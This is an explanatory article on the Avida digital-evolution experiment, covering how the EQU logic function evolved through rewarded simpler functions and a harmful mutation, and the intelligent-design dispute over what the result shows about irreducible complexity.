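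Lenski and colleagues wrote the ancestor by hand. Fifteen of its instructions copied the genome, and the other 35 were idle copies of nop-C. It had no nand instruction, and without an IO instruction it could not take in or output numbers.

The organisms compete for processing time. Each receives a share proportional to its genome length times its merit, a multiplier it earns by performing rewarded functions. Scaling by length offsets the extra copying a long genome needs, which largely removes the advantage that short programs had in Tierra. Fitness equals merit times copying efficiency, so an organism that doubles its merit reproduces twice as fast. If such an organism appeared in a well-mixed population of 3,600, its descendants would make up half the population after about 12 generations. On the grid this takes longer, because offspring stay close to their parents.

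In Avida, the experimenters decide which functions earn processing time, and the organisms that copy themselves faster displace the rest. No separate algorithm ranks the organisms and picks the parents, unlike in the simulation where animals evolved eyes.

### The nine rewarded functions

Lenski and colleagues rewarded every distinct logic operation on one or two inputs except ECHO, which repeats its input. The table shows the result of each operation for the four-digit inputs A = 1100 and B = 1010, which together contain every possible pair of digits. The organisms worked with 32-digit inputs.

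| Function | Outputs 1 where | Result | Fewest NANDs | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 0011 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 0111 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 1000 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 1101 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | A or B is 1 | 1110 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 0100 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | A and B are both 0 | 0001 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 0110 | 4 | 16 |
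| EQU | A and B agree | 1001 | 5 | 32 |

For OR_N and AND_N, the version with A and B swapped earns the same reward. The multiplier is 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of NAND operations needed to produce the function. An exhaustive search established these minimums, and EQU has the highest.

The rewards multiply. An organism that performs NOT, AND and OR has a merit of 2 × 4 × 8 = 64. One that performs all eight simpler functions has a merit of 2²⁰, or about a million, and adding EQU raises this to 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

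An organism earns the reward for a function only if its output is correct at all 32 positions, and only once in its life. The rewarded intermediate steps are therefore complete, simpler functions, not partly correct versions of EQU. This corresponds to what Behe calls an indirect route. In Nilsson and Pelger's model, by contrast, one function, vision, improves throughout.

### Building EQU from five NANDs

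NAND outputs 0 only where both inputs are 1. All the other functions can be built from it, and five NANDs are enough for EQU:

| Operation | Output | Rewarded function |
|---|---|---|
| A NAND B | 0111 | NAND |
| A NAND 0111 | 1011 | OR_N (with A and B exchanged) |
| B NAND 0111 | 1101 | OR_N |
| 1011 NAND 1101 | 0110 | XOR |
| 0110 NAND 0110 | 1001 | EQU |

The first NAND outputs 0 at the position where A and B are both 1. The second combines this result with A, and the third combines it with B. Each outputs a single 0, at a different one of the two positions where the inputs differ. The fourth combines these two results and outputs 1 at only those two positions, which is XOR. The fifth combines the XOR string with itself, which reverses every digit, so it outputs 1 where A and B agree.

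NAND, OR_N and XOR, the intermediate results in computing EQU, are each rewarded, which makes them possible precursor functions for EQU. A program that output all three would earn 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 before reaching EQU, counting the two forms of OR_N once.

A working program for EQU needs more than the five NAND operations. In *Supplementary Information for Nature article* (2003), the shortest one that Lenski and colleagues could write has 19 instructions. Five are NANDs and three are IOs. The other 11 store numbers, move them and select registers, because each NAND overwrites a register that may hold something the program needs later. The program cannot reproduce, and nobody has proved that it is the shortest possible.

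There are 26¹⁹ sequences of 19 instructions, so a random one would match this program about once in 8 × 10²⁶ attempts. Many other programs also perform EQU, so the chance of producing it by mutation alone is higher by an unknown factor. Still, each of the 50 populations tried only about 12 million different genomes on average. Zimmer (2005), in a *Discover* article about the Avida laboratory, rounds the chance of matching this one program to one in a thousand trillion trillion and mistakenly presents it as the chance that mutation alone would produce EQU.

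Sampling random programs directly gives a better idea of how rare these functions are. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017), in *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, generated random Avida genomes of 100 instructions until they had 1,000 that could copy themselves. This took 1.5 billion genomes, and none of the 1,000 performed any of the nine functions. The researchers then tested every possible single-instruction change to each one, 2.5 million mutants in all. Only 13 of the 512 possible combinations of functions appeared among these mutants, and more complex combinations appeared less often. A program that only reproduces is therefore sometimes one mutation away from a simple function such as NOT, but complex functions are much harder to reach.

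### One line of descent

Lenski and colleagues took the most abundant genotype at the end of one successful run and traced its line of descent, the chain of parents and offspring from the ancestor to that genotype. Over many thousands of generations in this line, an offspring differed from its parent 344 times. Each of these changes counts as a step, usually a single mutation.

EQU first appeared at step 111, after 27,450 updates. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were deleterious, meaning they lowered it. Beneficial mutations make up a much smaller share of all the mutations that occur in Avida. They are common here because this is the line whose descendants took over the population.

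The following table, worked out from the published list of genomes, shows every step up to EQU at which the organism gained or lost a function. The last column gives the organism's fitness as a multiple of its parent's.

| Step | Gained | Lost | Merit afterwards | Fitness relative to parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | NAND | | 2 | 2.01 |
| 20 | OR_N | NAND | 4 | 2.01 |
| 22 | NAND | | 8 | 2.00 |
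| 34 | NOT | | 16 | 2.00 |
| 40 | AND | NOT | 32 | 2.00 |
| 42 | AND_N | | 256 | 8.00 |
| 56 | NOR | AND | 1,024 | 4.00 |
| 61 | NOT | | 2,048 | 1.98 |
| 85 | OR | OR_N | 4,096 | 1.98 |
| 87 | OR_N | NAND | 8,192 | 2.00 |
| 96 | NAND | | 16,384 | 2.00 |
| 100 | AND | | 65,536 | 2.90 |
| 110 | | NAND | 32,768 | 0.49 |
| 111 | EQU | AND | 262,144 | 8.00 |

No single mutation in the ancestor could have produced even the simplest function, and this lineage gained its first function at step 17. Mutations at steps 5, 6 and 16 added IO instructions, which the ancestor lacked, and changed fitness by about 1% or less. At step 17, a nand instruction replaced one of the idle nop-Cs among them, and the organism performed NAND. At step 20, another nand appeared two positions earlier and changed the output from NAND to OR_N. Fitness still doubled, because OR_N multiplies merit by 4 and NAND only by 2.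 At step 22, a third nand restored NAND, and the organism then performed both functions.

Six of the 13 steps that gained a function also lost a simpler one, and the line lost and regained NAND twice before losing it again at step 110. When functions share instructions, it is hard to change one without affecting the others. *Data from: Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, the record of a later Avida study, describes how selection on one function could cause the complete loss of another. Most pairs of functions could still separate when selection pushed them in opposite directions.

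Some of the beneficial steps improved copying rather than logic. At steps 3, 25 and 44, the loop that copies the genome gained an extra copy instruction, so each pass copied more of the genome. Fitness rose by 36%, 15% and 8% respectively. The line also went through long periods without much progress. After step 61, for example, it gained no function for about 7,400 updates, although mutations continued to alter its genome.

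The lineage reached EQU by a different route from the worked example. It performed NAND and OR_N early on, but it never performed XOR before EQU, although XOR comes just before EQU in the shortest construction. It did perform AND, OR, AND_N and NOR, none of which is among that construction's five results. The scheme rewarded many precursor functions without determining which of them EQU would use.

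### The harmful mutation before EQU

At step 109 the organism performed every function except XOR and EQU. Its merit was 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 8 × 8 × 16 = 65,536. The mutation at step 110 replaced a nop-C that followed an IO instruction, which changed the register the IO used. The resulting organism could no longer perform NAND, which halved its merit to 32,768, and its fitness fell to 0.49 times its parent's.

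Only two organisms had this genotype. Thirteen updates after it arose, one of them produced an offspring in which the neighbouring IO had become a push, an instruction that copies a register onto a stack. The offspring could perform EQU, which multiplied its merit by 32, but could no longer perform AND, which divided its merit by 4. Merit therefore rose eightfold, from 32,768 to 262,144. Because merit had halved in the previous step, the offspring had four times the merit of its ancestor at step 109.

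The harmful mutation at step 110, which destroyed NAND, was necessary for EQU in this genome. When Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism lost EQU. They ran this test because the mutation could have spread without contributing to EQU. Avida organisms in this experiment reproduced asexually, so a harmful mutation could spread simply because it was in the same genome as a very useful one, an effect known as hitchhiking.

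The reversal also shows that the second mutation was not enough alone, because the repaired genome was the genome of step 109 with the second mutation added. EQU required both mutations, and the first was harmful until the second occurred. By the definition Behe proposed in 2002, this pathway contained an unselected step. The second mutation soon followed the first because the harmful form could still reproduce, at half its parent's rate, and because one of the first two organisms that carried it happened to produce the right mutation. Sexual reproduction might have separated the two mutations again by mixing the genome with another.

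Fifteen of the 18 harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%, and these mutations may have spread by hitchhiking with beneficial ones. The worst, at step 63, interfered with copying and cut the program's fitness to 32% of its parent's, but the next mutation, in a distant part of the genome, undid the damage.

### The knockout test

A knockout test disables one instruction or part at a time to see which functions the organism loses. Lenski and colleagues ran this test on the organism at step 111, whose genome had 60 instructions. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and recorded what the altered program could still do. In 35 of the 60 cases, the program could no longer perform EQU.

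Of these 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for at least one of the five simpler functions that the organism still performed. The overlap with earlier functions may be larger, since some of the other 13 could have been needed for NAND or AND, which the organism had just lost. Three of the 35 were also essential for reproduction.

The mutation at step 111 could complete EQU, which depended on 35 instructions, because 34 of them were already in place. Eight came from the ancestor, and earlier mutations had added the other 26, one or a few at a time. Many of these accumulated because they contributed to functions that already earned processing time. The mutation at step 111 added the last instruction. Losing any of the 35 would have destroyed EQU, but the reward was so large that selection quickly removed mutants that lost it, and EQU lasted to the end of the run.

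Behe's first definition was meant to exclude this combination. The 35 instructions fit the definition, since they work together and EQU stops if any one is missing. The other 25 don't matter, because Behe allows extras beside the essential parts. The Panda's Thumb post on the experiment drew this conclusion in 2004. Pennock made the same argument a year later as an expert witness in a court case on the teaching of intelligent design. In his testimony, reproduced by TalkOrigins, he called the result a direct refutation. He added that the 2003 paper did not raise the point, because its purpose was to test a general hypothesis about how complex features arise.

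Pennock is right about the definition. EQU depended on 35 instructions, but only two mutations, the harmful one and the one that completed EQU, had to be combined before selection favoured the result. Behe later insisted that the system must *necessarily* have several parts, but this makes little difference here, because EQU needs at least five NAND operations, plus instructions to read the inputs, store intermediate results and output the answer. No single instruction could have performed it even poorly. But EQU evolved by an indirect route, which Behe had called improbable rather than impossible. The probability of such routes depends on how many simpler functions are useful, and in this experiment the researchers decided that.

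### Differences among the 23 successful populations

The 50 populations evolved under identical conditions except for the random numbers. In the 23 that evolved EQU, it first appeared after 51 to 721 steps. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough, because the ancestor already contained three of the instructions in the 19-instruction program. Even the quickest line took three times as many steps. Mutations accumulated because of their effects at the time, or without having any effect, rather than because they led toward EQU.

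The final change that produced EQU also varied, with a single mutation in 19 populations and a double mutation in the other four. Some mutations replaced an instruction, others inserted or deleted one, and one duplicated a short stretch of the genome. The replacements alone introduced ten different instructions. Which mutation completed EQU depended on the existing genome, so no particular "EQU mutation" was required.

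Twenty of these 23 mutations also destroyed at least one function that the parent had performed, and 13 made copying less efficient. If EQU had earned no reward, 20 of the 23 would have lowered fitness. In five populations, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was also harmful, as in the line described above. Reversing that earlier mutation eliminated EQU in three of the five, including that line. Three cases do not show whether harmful mutations generally help complex functions evolve. Later researchers tested this by forbidding harmful mutations.

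The finished programs were just as different. The first organisms to perform EQU had genomes of 49 to 356 instructions, and knockout tests found that EQU depended on between 17 and 43 of them, with a median of 28. The lowest count, 17, is two fewer than the number of instructions in the shortest EQU program the researchers could write, but that organism turned out to have some duplicate machinery. The tests removed one instruction at a time, so they counted neither of two instructions if either could do the job, which makes the counts minimums.

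Ofria told Zimmer that the 23 solutions "were all done in completely different ways". Sampling by Fortuna and colleagues helps explain this. For every combination of functions, they found pairs of genomes that performed the same functions but differed at all 100 positions. Any particular program for EQU is extremely unlikely to evolve, yet nearly half the populations evolved one, which suggests that many programs and routes were available.

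The success rate of 23 in 50 also depended on the set-up. In the original experiment, the supply of numbers to process was unlimited, and a single type of organism usually took over each population. Ofria later repeated the experiment with limited supplies, so that a function brought a smaller reward when many organisms were using it. This allowed several specialised types to coexist. According to Zimmer, every population evolved EQU, in about a fifth of the time. Ofria suspects that the greater variety provided more starting points.

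The parents of the first organisms to perform EQU each performed at least four of the eight simpler functions, and the median was seven. But no particular function was indispensable, since each of the eight was missing from at least one parent. The parent in the line described above, for instance, performed neither NAND nor XOR.

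## Removing the rewards for simpler functions, and the dispute over what the result shows

In the 50 populations described so far, organisms earned extra processing time for each of the eight simpler functions. To test how much EQU depended on these rewards, Lenski and colleagues removed some of them and kept all other conditions the same. They removed the reward for each simpler function in turn, then for each possible pair, and ran ten populations under each of the 36 resulting reward schemes (8 + 28). In 50 further populations, they rewarded only EQU.

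| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Evolved EQU | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| All except one or two simpler functions | 360 | 124 | 34% |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 | 0% |

EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 schemes, so it does not depend on a reward for any particular simpler function or pair. The fall from 46% to 34% may be due to chance, since a fall at least this large would occur about 8% of the time even if removing one or two rewards had no effect. Ten populations per scheme are also too few to show which rewards help most.

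None of the populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million in the fully rewarded populations. They tested more because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. If the other rewards made no difference, the chance that all 23 successes would fall in the fully rewarded group would be about 4 in a billion.

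### What fifty failures show

EQU might still be able to evolve without the other rewards, even though all 50 runs failed to produce it. If a run has a probability p of producing EQU, the probability that 50 runs all fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.058, so at 95% confidence the chance per run is below about 6%.

The true chance is probably much smaller. The best estimate comes from Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2009), three critics of the experiment who support intelligent design. In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, they generated about 24 billion Avida programs of 100 instructions each. Fifteen of the instructions copied the genome, and the other 85 were drawn at random from a set that excluded two instructions that move the processor around and nearly always prevent EQU. Twenty-one programs performed EQU. Assuming that any program with either of the excluded instructions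 fails, they calculated that about one in a trillion programs would perform EQU if the 85 were drawn from the full set.

That is far more than the 1 in 8 × 10²⁶ for the shortest hand-written program, because many different programs work. It is still too few for a blind search. The 50 populations tested about 1.1 billion genotypes between them, so at one in a trillion the chance that even one population would find EQU was about 1 in 1,000. (The comparison is rough. An evolving population tests close relatives of programs that already reproduce, not random ones, and these genomes were shorter.)

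### Producing a function and keeping it

Mutation alone produces most of the simpler functions. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, ran 20 populations for about 10,000 generations without rewarding anything. NOT, NAND, OR_N and AND_N appeared in all 20, AND in 19, OR in 16 and NOR in 12. XOR and EQU never appeared. None of the seven became common. NOT, the most frequent, never appeared in more than 134 of a population's 3,600 organisms, and NOR typically peaked at two. Mutations kept producing and destroying these functions, and organisms that had them gained no advantage.

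This helps explain why the populations rewarded only for EQU failed. Simpler functions probably arose in them many times but were lost before further mutations could build on them. A reward keeps a function in the population and spreads it to thousands of organisms, any of which may then acquire the next useful mutation.

The smallest reward in the 2003 experiment doubled fitness. Nelson and Sanford tested smaller rewards, the same for all nine functions, and counted a function as evolved if at least half the organisms performed it at the end. An average of 5.8 functions evolved when each raised fitness by 25%, and none evolved when each raised it by 7.5% or less. In a second set of runs, populations first evolved the functions under the usual large rewards and then spent another 10,000 generations under small ones. They kept an average of 7.65 functions with rewards of 25% and none with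 rewards of 7.5% or less.

The 7.5% threshold is too high for ordinary chance in a small population to explain. Nelson and Sanford quote a standard rule that chance outweighs selection when an advantage is smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. For 3,600 organisms that is about 0.014%, and 7.5% is more than 500 times higher. Nelson and Sanford attribute much of the difference to noise in Avida, such as the random placement of offspring on the grid.

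The mutation rate is enough to account for most of it, however. They used the default settings of a later version of Avida, in which each copied instruction has a 0.0075 chance of mutating, three times the 2003 rate. Their ancestor was also twice as long, so it averaged 100 × 0.0075 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.85 mutations per copy, compared with 0.225 in 2003. Suppose a function depends on k instructions and each mutates with probability u. Only a fraction (1 − u)ᵏ of offspring inherit the function intact, so a reward s can preserve it only if

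(1 + s)(1 − u)ᵏ > 1

At a mutation rate of 0.0075, a function that depends on 10 instructions needs a reward of more than 7.8%. One that depends on 28, the median for EQU in the 2003 study, needs more than 23%. At the 2003 rate of 0.0025, these figures fall to 2.5% and 7.3%. This calculation leaves out insertions, deletions and mutations that restore a lost function, but its thresholds are about the same size as those Nelson and Sanford observed.

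They did test a lower mutation rate, 0.5 per copy, and the functions that evolved reached 90% of organisms on average instead of 84.5%. But those runs used the usual large rewards, and they report no runs that combine small rewards with a low mutation rate. This matters because they conclude that mutations of small effect may be a substantial barrier to evolution in nature. Their own comparison with bacteria provides evidence against that conclusion. In one *E. coli* experiment, a mutation that raised fitness by only about 1.4% took over the population within 2,000 generations.

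They are right that Avida's rewards are enormous by biological standards. Under the default settings, fitness rose about 20-million-fold in 10,000 generations, whereas *E. coli* in a comparable experiment grew about 48% faster after the same number. The 2003 results are therefore weak evidence of how quickly real organisms acquire complex features. The small-reward runs also show that a rewarded intermediate step must be useful enough to spread faster than mutations destroy it.

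It also matters which functions earn the rewards. Nelson and Sanford (2013), in *Computational Evolution Experiments Reveal a Net Loss of Genetic Information Despite Selection*, withdrew the default rewards one function at a time, with 20 runs at each stage. EQU evolved once when NOR and XOR were the only simpler functions still rewarded, but never when NOT and NAND were the only ones. It also never evolved when only one or none of the eight simpler functions earned a reward. Nelson and Sanford conclude that EQU needs at least two rewarded precursors. That is too strong, since 20 failures are compatible with a chance of up to 14% per run. The pattern still makes sense, because mutation produces NOT and NAND all the time, so a population can find them again with little help from a reward, whereas XOR hardly ever appears unless selection has preserved something to build it from.

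### The charge of stacking the deck

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that simpler useful functions could lead to. They answered that this is "precisely what evolutionary theory requires". Darwin's theory predicts that complex features can evolve where intermediate forms are useful, not that they will evolve under any conditions. To test that, an experimenter has to provide useful intermediates in some runs and withhold them in others, and the 2003 experiment did both.

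Critics made the objection anyway, most publicly after Pennock testified about the experiment in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, the 2005 Pennsylvania trial. Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, replied that EQU was "destined to evolve" because each simpler function greatly improved fitness. Richard Hoppe answered him in *Desperately Dissing Avida*, a post on the blog The Panda's Thumb. He pointed out that the mutations were random, that many were harmful or lethal, and that whole lineages died out in every run. In his own runs, he had also seen populations reach the most complex functions, though more slowly, when the rewards rose less steeply. The simplest answer to Luskin is that 27 of the 50 fully rewarded populations never evolved EQU.

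Luskin also argued that the 50 populations with a reward only for EQU were the accurate model of irreducible complexity, because in them nothing was useful until the whole function worked. Since none of them evolved EQU, he said, the experiment had confirmed that irreducibly complex features cannot evolve. In a 2013 volume that Behe, Dembski and Marks helped to edit, Nelson and Sanford read the result in much the same way. They define irreducible complexity as complexity that cannot be reduced to parts with a selective advantage of their own.

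On this definition, the same program can be irreducibly complex in one environment and not in another. The 35 instructions behind EQU in the lineage described earlier would count as irreducibly complex if only EQU earned processing time, but not if the simpler functions did too. Luskin's reading preserves the claim that irreducible complexity blocks evolution, but only by making the term mean "has no useful intermediates". Before applying the term to the flagellum, a critic would have to show that it had no useful intermediates, which is the point in dispute.

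In *Deconstructing Avida*, Dembski (2009) complained that the 2003 paper never cites Behe or any other supporter of intelligent design, although Adami had ended a talk on Avida with a slide of Behe's book and Pennock had used the paper against Behe in his expert report for the trial. Dembski called this hypocrisy because scientists who deny that intelligent design is science had tested it. The complaint is fair evidence of what motivated at least two members of the team, but their motives don't affect the experimental results of 23 successes and 50 failures.

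### Active information

The 2009 paper by Ewert, Dembski and Marks tries to put a number on how much help the rewards give. It compares two probabilities. One, p, is the chance that a blind random search succeeds, and the other, q, is the chance that the assisted search succeeds under the same limits. From these it defines three quantities, in bits:

- endogenous information, the difficulty of the problem: −log₂ p
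- exogenous information, the difficulty that remains with assistance: −log₂ q
- active information, the difference between them: log₂(q/p)

If a blind search succeeds once in 1,024 attempts and an assisted one succeeds half the time, the difficulty falls from 10 bits to 1, so the active information is 9 bits.

A single random program has a one-in-a-trillion chance of performing EQU, which gives an endogenous information of about 40 bits. A whole Avida run executes about 10.8 billion instructions, enough to try about 5.5 million random programs. The chance that at least one of them would perform EQU is about 5 in a million. With all the rewards in place, EQU evolved in 346 of the critics' 353 Avida runs, or 98%. By the critics' definition, the active information of such a run is therefore log₂(0.98/0.0000053), or about 17 bits.

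Ewert and colleagues call the contribution from rewarding simpler functions "stair step active information", and they measured it by removing some of those rewards. Without rewards for XOR and NOR, 319 of 353 runs still succeeded. When they also removed the rewards for OR and AND_N, 227 succeeded, and when they removed those for AND and OR_N instead, 222 did. Success rates were higher than in 2003 in every condition, but removing rewards lowered them in both studies. They also found other sources of help. The designers had filled the unused part of the ancestor with nop-C, an instruction that helps programs perform EQU by selecting a register where they can keep an intermediate result. Filling it with nop-A or nop-B instead lowered the number of successes to 324 and 318 respectively.

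Other results in the same paper count against the idea that the designers tuned Avida to find EQU. Many of the 26 instructions mostly hindered the search. With only 14 of them, every run succeeded, and the search was about five times as efficient by Ewert and colleagues' measure. They also wrote a much simpler search that changes one random instruction at a time in a single program and keeps the change unless fitness falls. With the same rewards, it succeeded in all 353 runs and was about 13 times as efficient as Avida. They present this as evidence that Avida uses its information poorly. It is equally good evidence that even a very crude form of selection can easily follow a path of rewarded steps to EQU.

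Both sides agree that the rewards matter. *Minivida*, the critics' simplified web version of Avida, lets visitors switch off the reward for each function, and the critics call the simpler functions "stepping stones" in its introduction. The two sides disagree about where such help can come from. Ewert and colleagues rely on the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no search method beats blind search on average over all possible problems. A method that does well must therefore suit its problem, and they infer that somebody has to supply the knowledge that makes it suitable.

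The theorem does not support that last step. An average over all possible problems gives most of its weight to worlds without any pattern, where nearly identical organisms are no more alike in fitness than unrelated ones. Gradual evolution would fail there, but the actual world has patterns that nobody has to add. In the eye model, a slightly deeper pit gives slightly better vision because of the geometry of light and shade. Selection for vision would score well on active information, and that information would come from optics. A reader called Nakashima, commenting under Dembski's announcement of the paper, made the related point that the critics had located Avida's active information in its instruction set, rewards and starting conditions, which correspond to the physics and chemistry of its world, and had found none that entered while the programs were evolving.

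Active information thus measures how well a search suits its problem. For Avida, it confirms that the rewards made EQU much easier to find, which the 50 failures had already shown. It cannot show whether living things get comparable help, because nobody knows the value of q for real organisms.

### Parts that are too simple

In 2014 Ewert published a longer critique of five computer models of evolution, including Avida, in *Bio-Complexity*, a journal linked to the Discovery Institute. He argued that Avida had not produced irreducible complexity because its parts are trivial. He counted a part only if it was so improbable that chance could not assemble a system of three such parts within the model. He assumed that an Avida run involves about 50 million organisms. The cube root of 50 million is about 368, so each part would have to be rarer than 1 in 368. An Avida instruction is one of only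 26, so it is too probable to qualify.

In *Once again, desperately dissing Avida*, on The Panda's Thumb, Hoppe objected that Behe's definition contains no such requirement and that Ewert had changed the standard. Ewert had compared instructions to amino acids, the 20 building blocks of proteins, which he also considered too simple to count as parts. Hoppe replied that proteins could then never be irreducibly complex, although other supporters of intelligent design say that they are. His best argument was that the 2003 experiment had already tested Ewert's worry that the parts were so simple that chance could put EQU together. If they were, the 50 populations without rewards for simpler functions should have evolved EQU, and none did.

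Ewert's threshold also applies only to systems of three parts. With 26 possible instructions, there are 26³ = 17,576 sequences of three but 26⁶, or about 309 million, sequences of six, so chance would not reliably produce a particular sequence of six among 50 million organisms. The evolved versions of EQU needed at least 17 instructions.

The objection does point to a real difference between Avida and living cells. In Avida, a single mutation can insert a nand instruction that works immediately. The parts of a flagellum are proteins. Most enzymes in *E. coli* are more than 300 amino acids long, and a cell cannot acquire a new protein of that length in a single random change. It has to modify or copy one it already has. Avida shows how evolution can combine working parts, but the system supplies those parts.

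### Real biology

Behe himself responded in 2003 that there was "precious little real biology in this project". He said the results would be more persuasive if the simulation had used genetic sequences instead of made-up computer programs. Pennock denied that Avida is only a simulation. A simulated storm produces no rain, but Avida's programs do copy themselves, inherit mutations and displace one another. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) summarises his 2007 argument that Avida is an instance of evolution by natural selection because it has inheritance, variation and differences in fitness.

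This answers part of Behe's complaint. A real case of mutation and selection producing a system that needs all its parts is a counterexample to the claim that they never can, whatever the organisms are made of. But evolution in Avida may differ in its details from evolution in bacteria, so we can't use Avida to learn bacteria's mutation rates, the strength of selection on them or the number of useful proteins within their reach.

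In *The Edge of Evolution* (2007), Behe criticised the rule that gives longer genomes more processing time for rewarding useless instructions, and called the result "survival of the fattest". Hoppe replied in *Behe Blows It (in other news, dog bites man)*, on The Panda's Thumb, that the rule only offsets the extra time needed to copy a longer genome. He added that many living species carry large amounts of DNA with no known use, which suggests that copying extra DNA is a small burden in nature too. But when Nelson and Sanford turned the rule off for their 2013 study, EQU evolved less often, particularly in populations that started with short genomes. They suggest that idle instructions are raw material for new functions, and that selection for shorter genomes removes them too early.

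Behe's book also gives a method for calculating the odds against evolution. If a feature needs several mutations that selection does not favour individually, he multiplies their probabilities together. Hoppe applied this method to the published lineage. He counted 28 instructions as necessary for EQU, fewer than the 35 in the 2003 paper, and found that seven of them had been neutral or harmful when they first appeared. In a genome of about 55 instructions, the chance that a mutation puts one particular instruction in one particular place is about 1/55 × 1/25, or 0.0007. For all seven, Behe's method gives odds of roughly 1 in 10²², yet this lineage and 22 others evolved EQU.

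Hoppe's sum shows that the odds against one path are not enough to rule out a feature. The calculation has to cover all the paths that lead to it. Neutral mutations can persist in the population until others occur, and mutations in other places could also have led to EQU. The sum does not prove that unselected steps are easy, because any particular history looks wildly improbable afterwards.

### Whether nature supplies the steps

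The most useful early assessment of the experiment came from Barton and Zuidema (2003), who had no stake in the dispute over design. In a commentary in *Evolution*, they judged the experiment by the standards of population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread. They wrote that the programs evolved broadly as one would expect. Even the harmful mutation just before EQU surprised them less than it had surprised the experimenters.

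Barton and Zuidema explained why with a short calculation. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s. Its carriers survive for about 1/s generations. If a second mutation that makes the pair beneficial arises at rate μ₂, successful pairs appear at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s. In the 2003 experiment, the chance of a particular replacement at a particular position was 0.0025/25 = 0.0001 per copy. If the first mutation halves fitness, the rate is 0.0001 × 0.0001/0.5, or 2 in 100 million births. A run had about 57 million births (3,600 organisms over 15,900 generations), so any given pair of this kind should appear about once per run. With a mutation rate of one in a billion, the same pair would need about 5 × 10¹⁷ births. Barton and Zuidema therefore thought such pairs unlikely in most real organisms, though they mention biological examples, such as paired changes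 in RNA molecules where the second change repairs the damage done by the first.

Barton and Zuidema's main point was that population genetics can predict how variants will spread once somebody specifies which variants can arise and how fit each one is, but it does not identify those variants. This gap is crucial for complex features, because their evolution depends on whether some route exists along which fitness keeps rising. Barton and Zuidema valued models like Avida because they at least generate variants that nobody lists in advance. But they also noted that EQU evolved because fit steps led up to it, "as allowed by the reward system".

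The experiment therefore shows that when simpler functions are useful, mutation and selection can find a complex one, by many routes and without any plan. It assumes that simpler functions are useful. As Ewert wrote in 2014, the question is whether real cases meet that requirement, and Avida "has simply assumed an answer". Hoppe replied that of course they do, because the real world is full of gradients. That is true in general, but it does not show that a gradient led to any particular feature.

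Evidence on the question has to come from living things, and both sides cite some. Nelson and Sanford point to experiments on an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. When researchers combined parts of two related versions that shared less than about 66% of their sequence, the hybrids usually did not work. But the intermediates that had to work during evolution were the forms between each modern enzyme and their common ancestor, not hybrids of the two modern enzymes.

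They also cite a calculation by Douglas Axe, another supporter of intelligent design, for a population of a billion bacteria that reproduce 1,000 times a year throughout the Earth's history. According to Axe, the bacteria could evolve adaptations that need up to six mutations if the intermediate stages are neutral, and up to two if they are harmful. Even if those limits are correct, they apply to each unrewarded stretch of a path, not to the whole path. A feature that needs hundreds of mutations can still evolve if useful stages are close enough together.

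On the other side, Hoppe cites a reconstruction of 120 possible paths from one form of a molecule to an improved one. In 18 of them, selection would favour every step, and a lineage needs only one such path. This is direct evidence that a continuous series of useful steps sometimes exists in nature, although these steps improve an existing molecule rather than produce a new machine with many parts.

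## Forbidding harmful mutations in digital organisms

EQU depended on a harmful mutation in three of the lineages that evolved it in 2003, including the one that lost NAND just beforehand. To find out whether such mutations matter in general, researchers can let digital organisms evolve without them. The 2003 article *Digital Evolution* lists this among Lenski's "impossible" experiments, because researchers have to check the effect of every mutation before it enters the population.

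Arthur Covert ran the experiment as a doctoral student at Michigan State University. He describes the methods in detail in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010). Covert, Lenski, Wilke and Ofria published the results, with some additions, in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013). They found that populations reached higher fitness when harmful mutations were allowed.

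### Testing each mutation as it arose

Covert rewarded the same nine functions as the 2003 experiment. Each population had up to 10,000 organisms and ran for 250,000 updates, or about 45,000 generations. Every genome had 50 instructions, and each offspring had a 25% chance of having one instruction changed. Before a mutated offspring entered the population, Avida ran its program on a separate simulated processor to calculate its fitness, then compared that fitness with its parent's.

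Each way of removing harmful mutations has a side effect. Covert could revert them by giving the offspring its parent's genome, but this reduces the supply of new variants, which might slow evolution by itself. Avida could instead replace them by drawing new mutations, up to 100 times, until it found a permitted one. This maintains the supply but makes all other kinds of mutation more common, including lethal ones, which leave an organism unable to reproduce. Covert therefore tried five versions. Two reverted harmful mutations and three replaced them, and one of those three also replaced lethal mutations. Two of the five tolerated losses of less than 1%.

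Covert ran 50 populations under each version and 50 controls that allowed all mutations. He measured the fitness of the most abundant genotype at the end of each run and compared the medians. In further runs, he removed other kinds of mutation in the same way.

| Mutations removed | Versions | Final fitness compared with the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | Significantly lower in all five |
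| Neutral | 5 | Significantly lower in three |
| Harmful and neutral | 5 | Far lower in all five |
| Lethal | 2 | No significant difference |

The version that replaced both harmful and lethal mutations gives the strongest evidence. Its organisms received only neutral and beneficial mutations, which should have been an advantage, but they still ended up less fit than the controls. However, in each of the five versions without harmful mutations, at least one population matched the highest fitness among the controls. Routes without a harmful step therefore existed, but populations restricted to them were less likely to reach high fitness.

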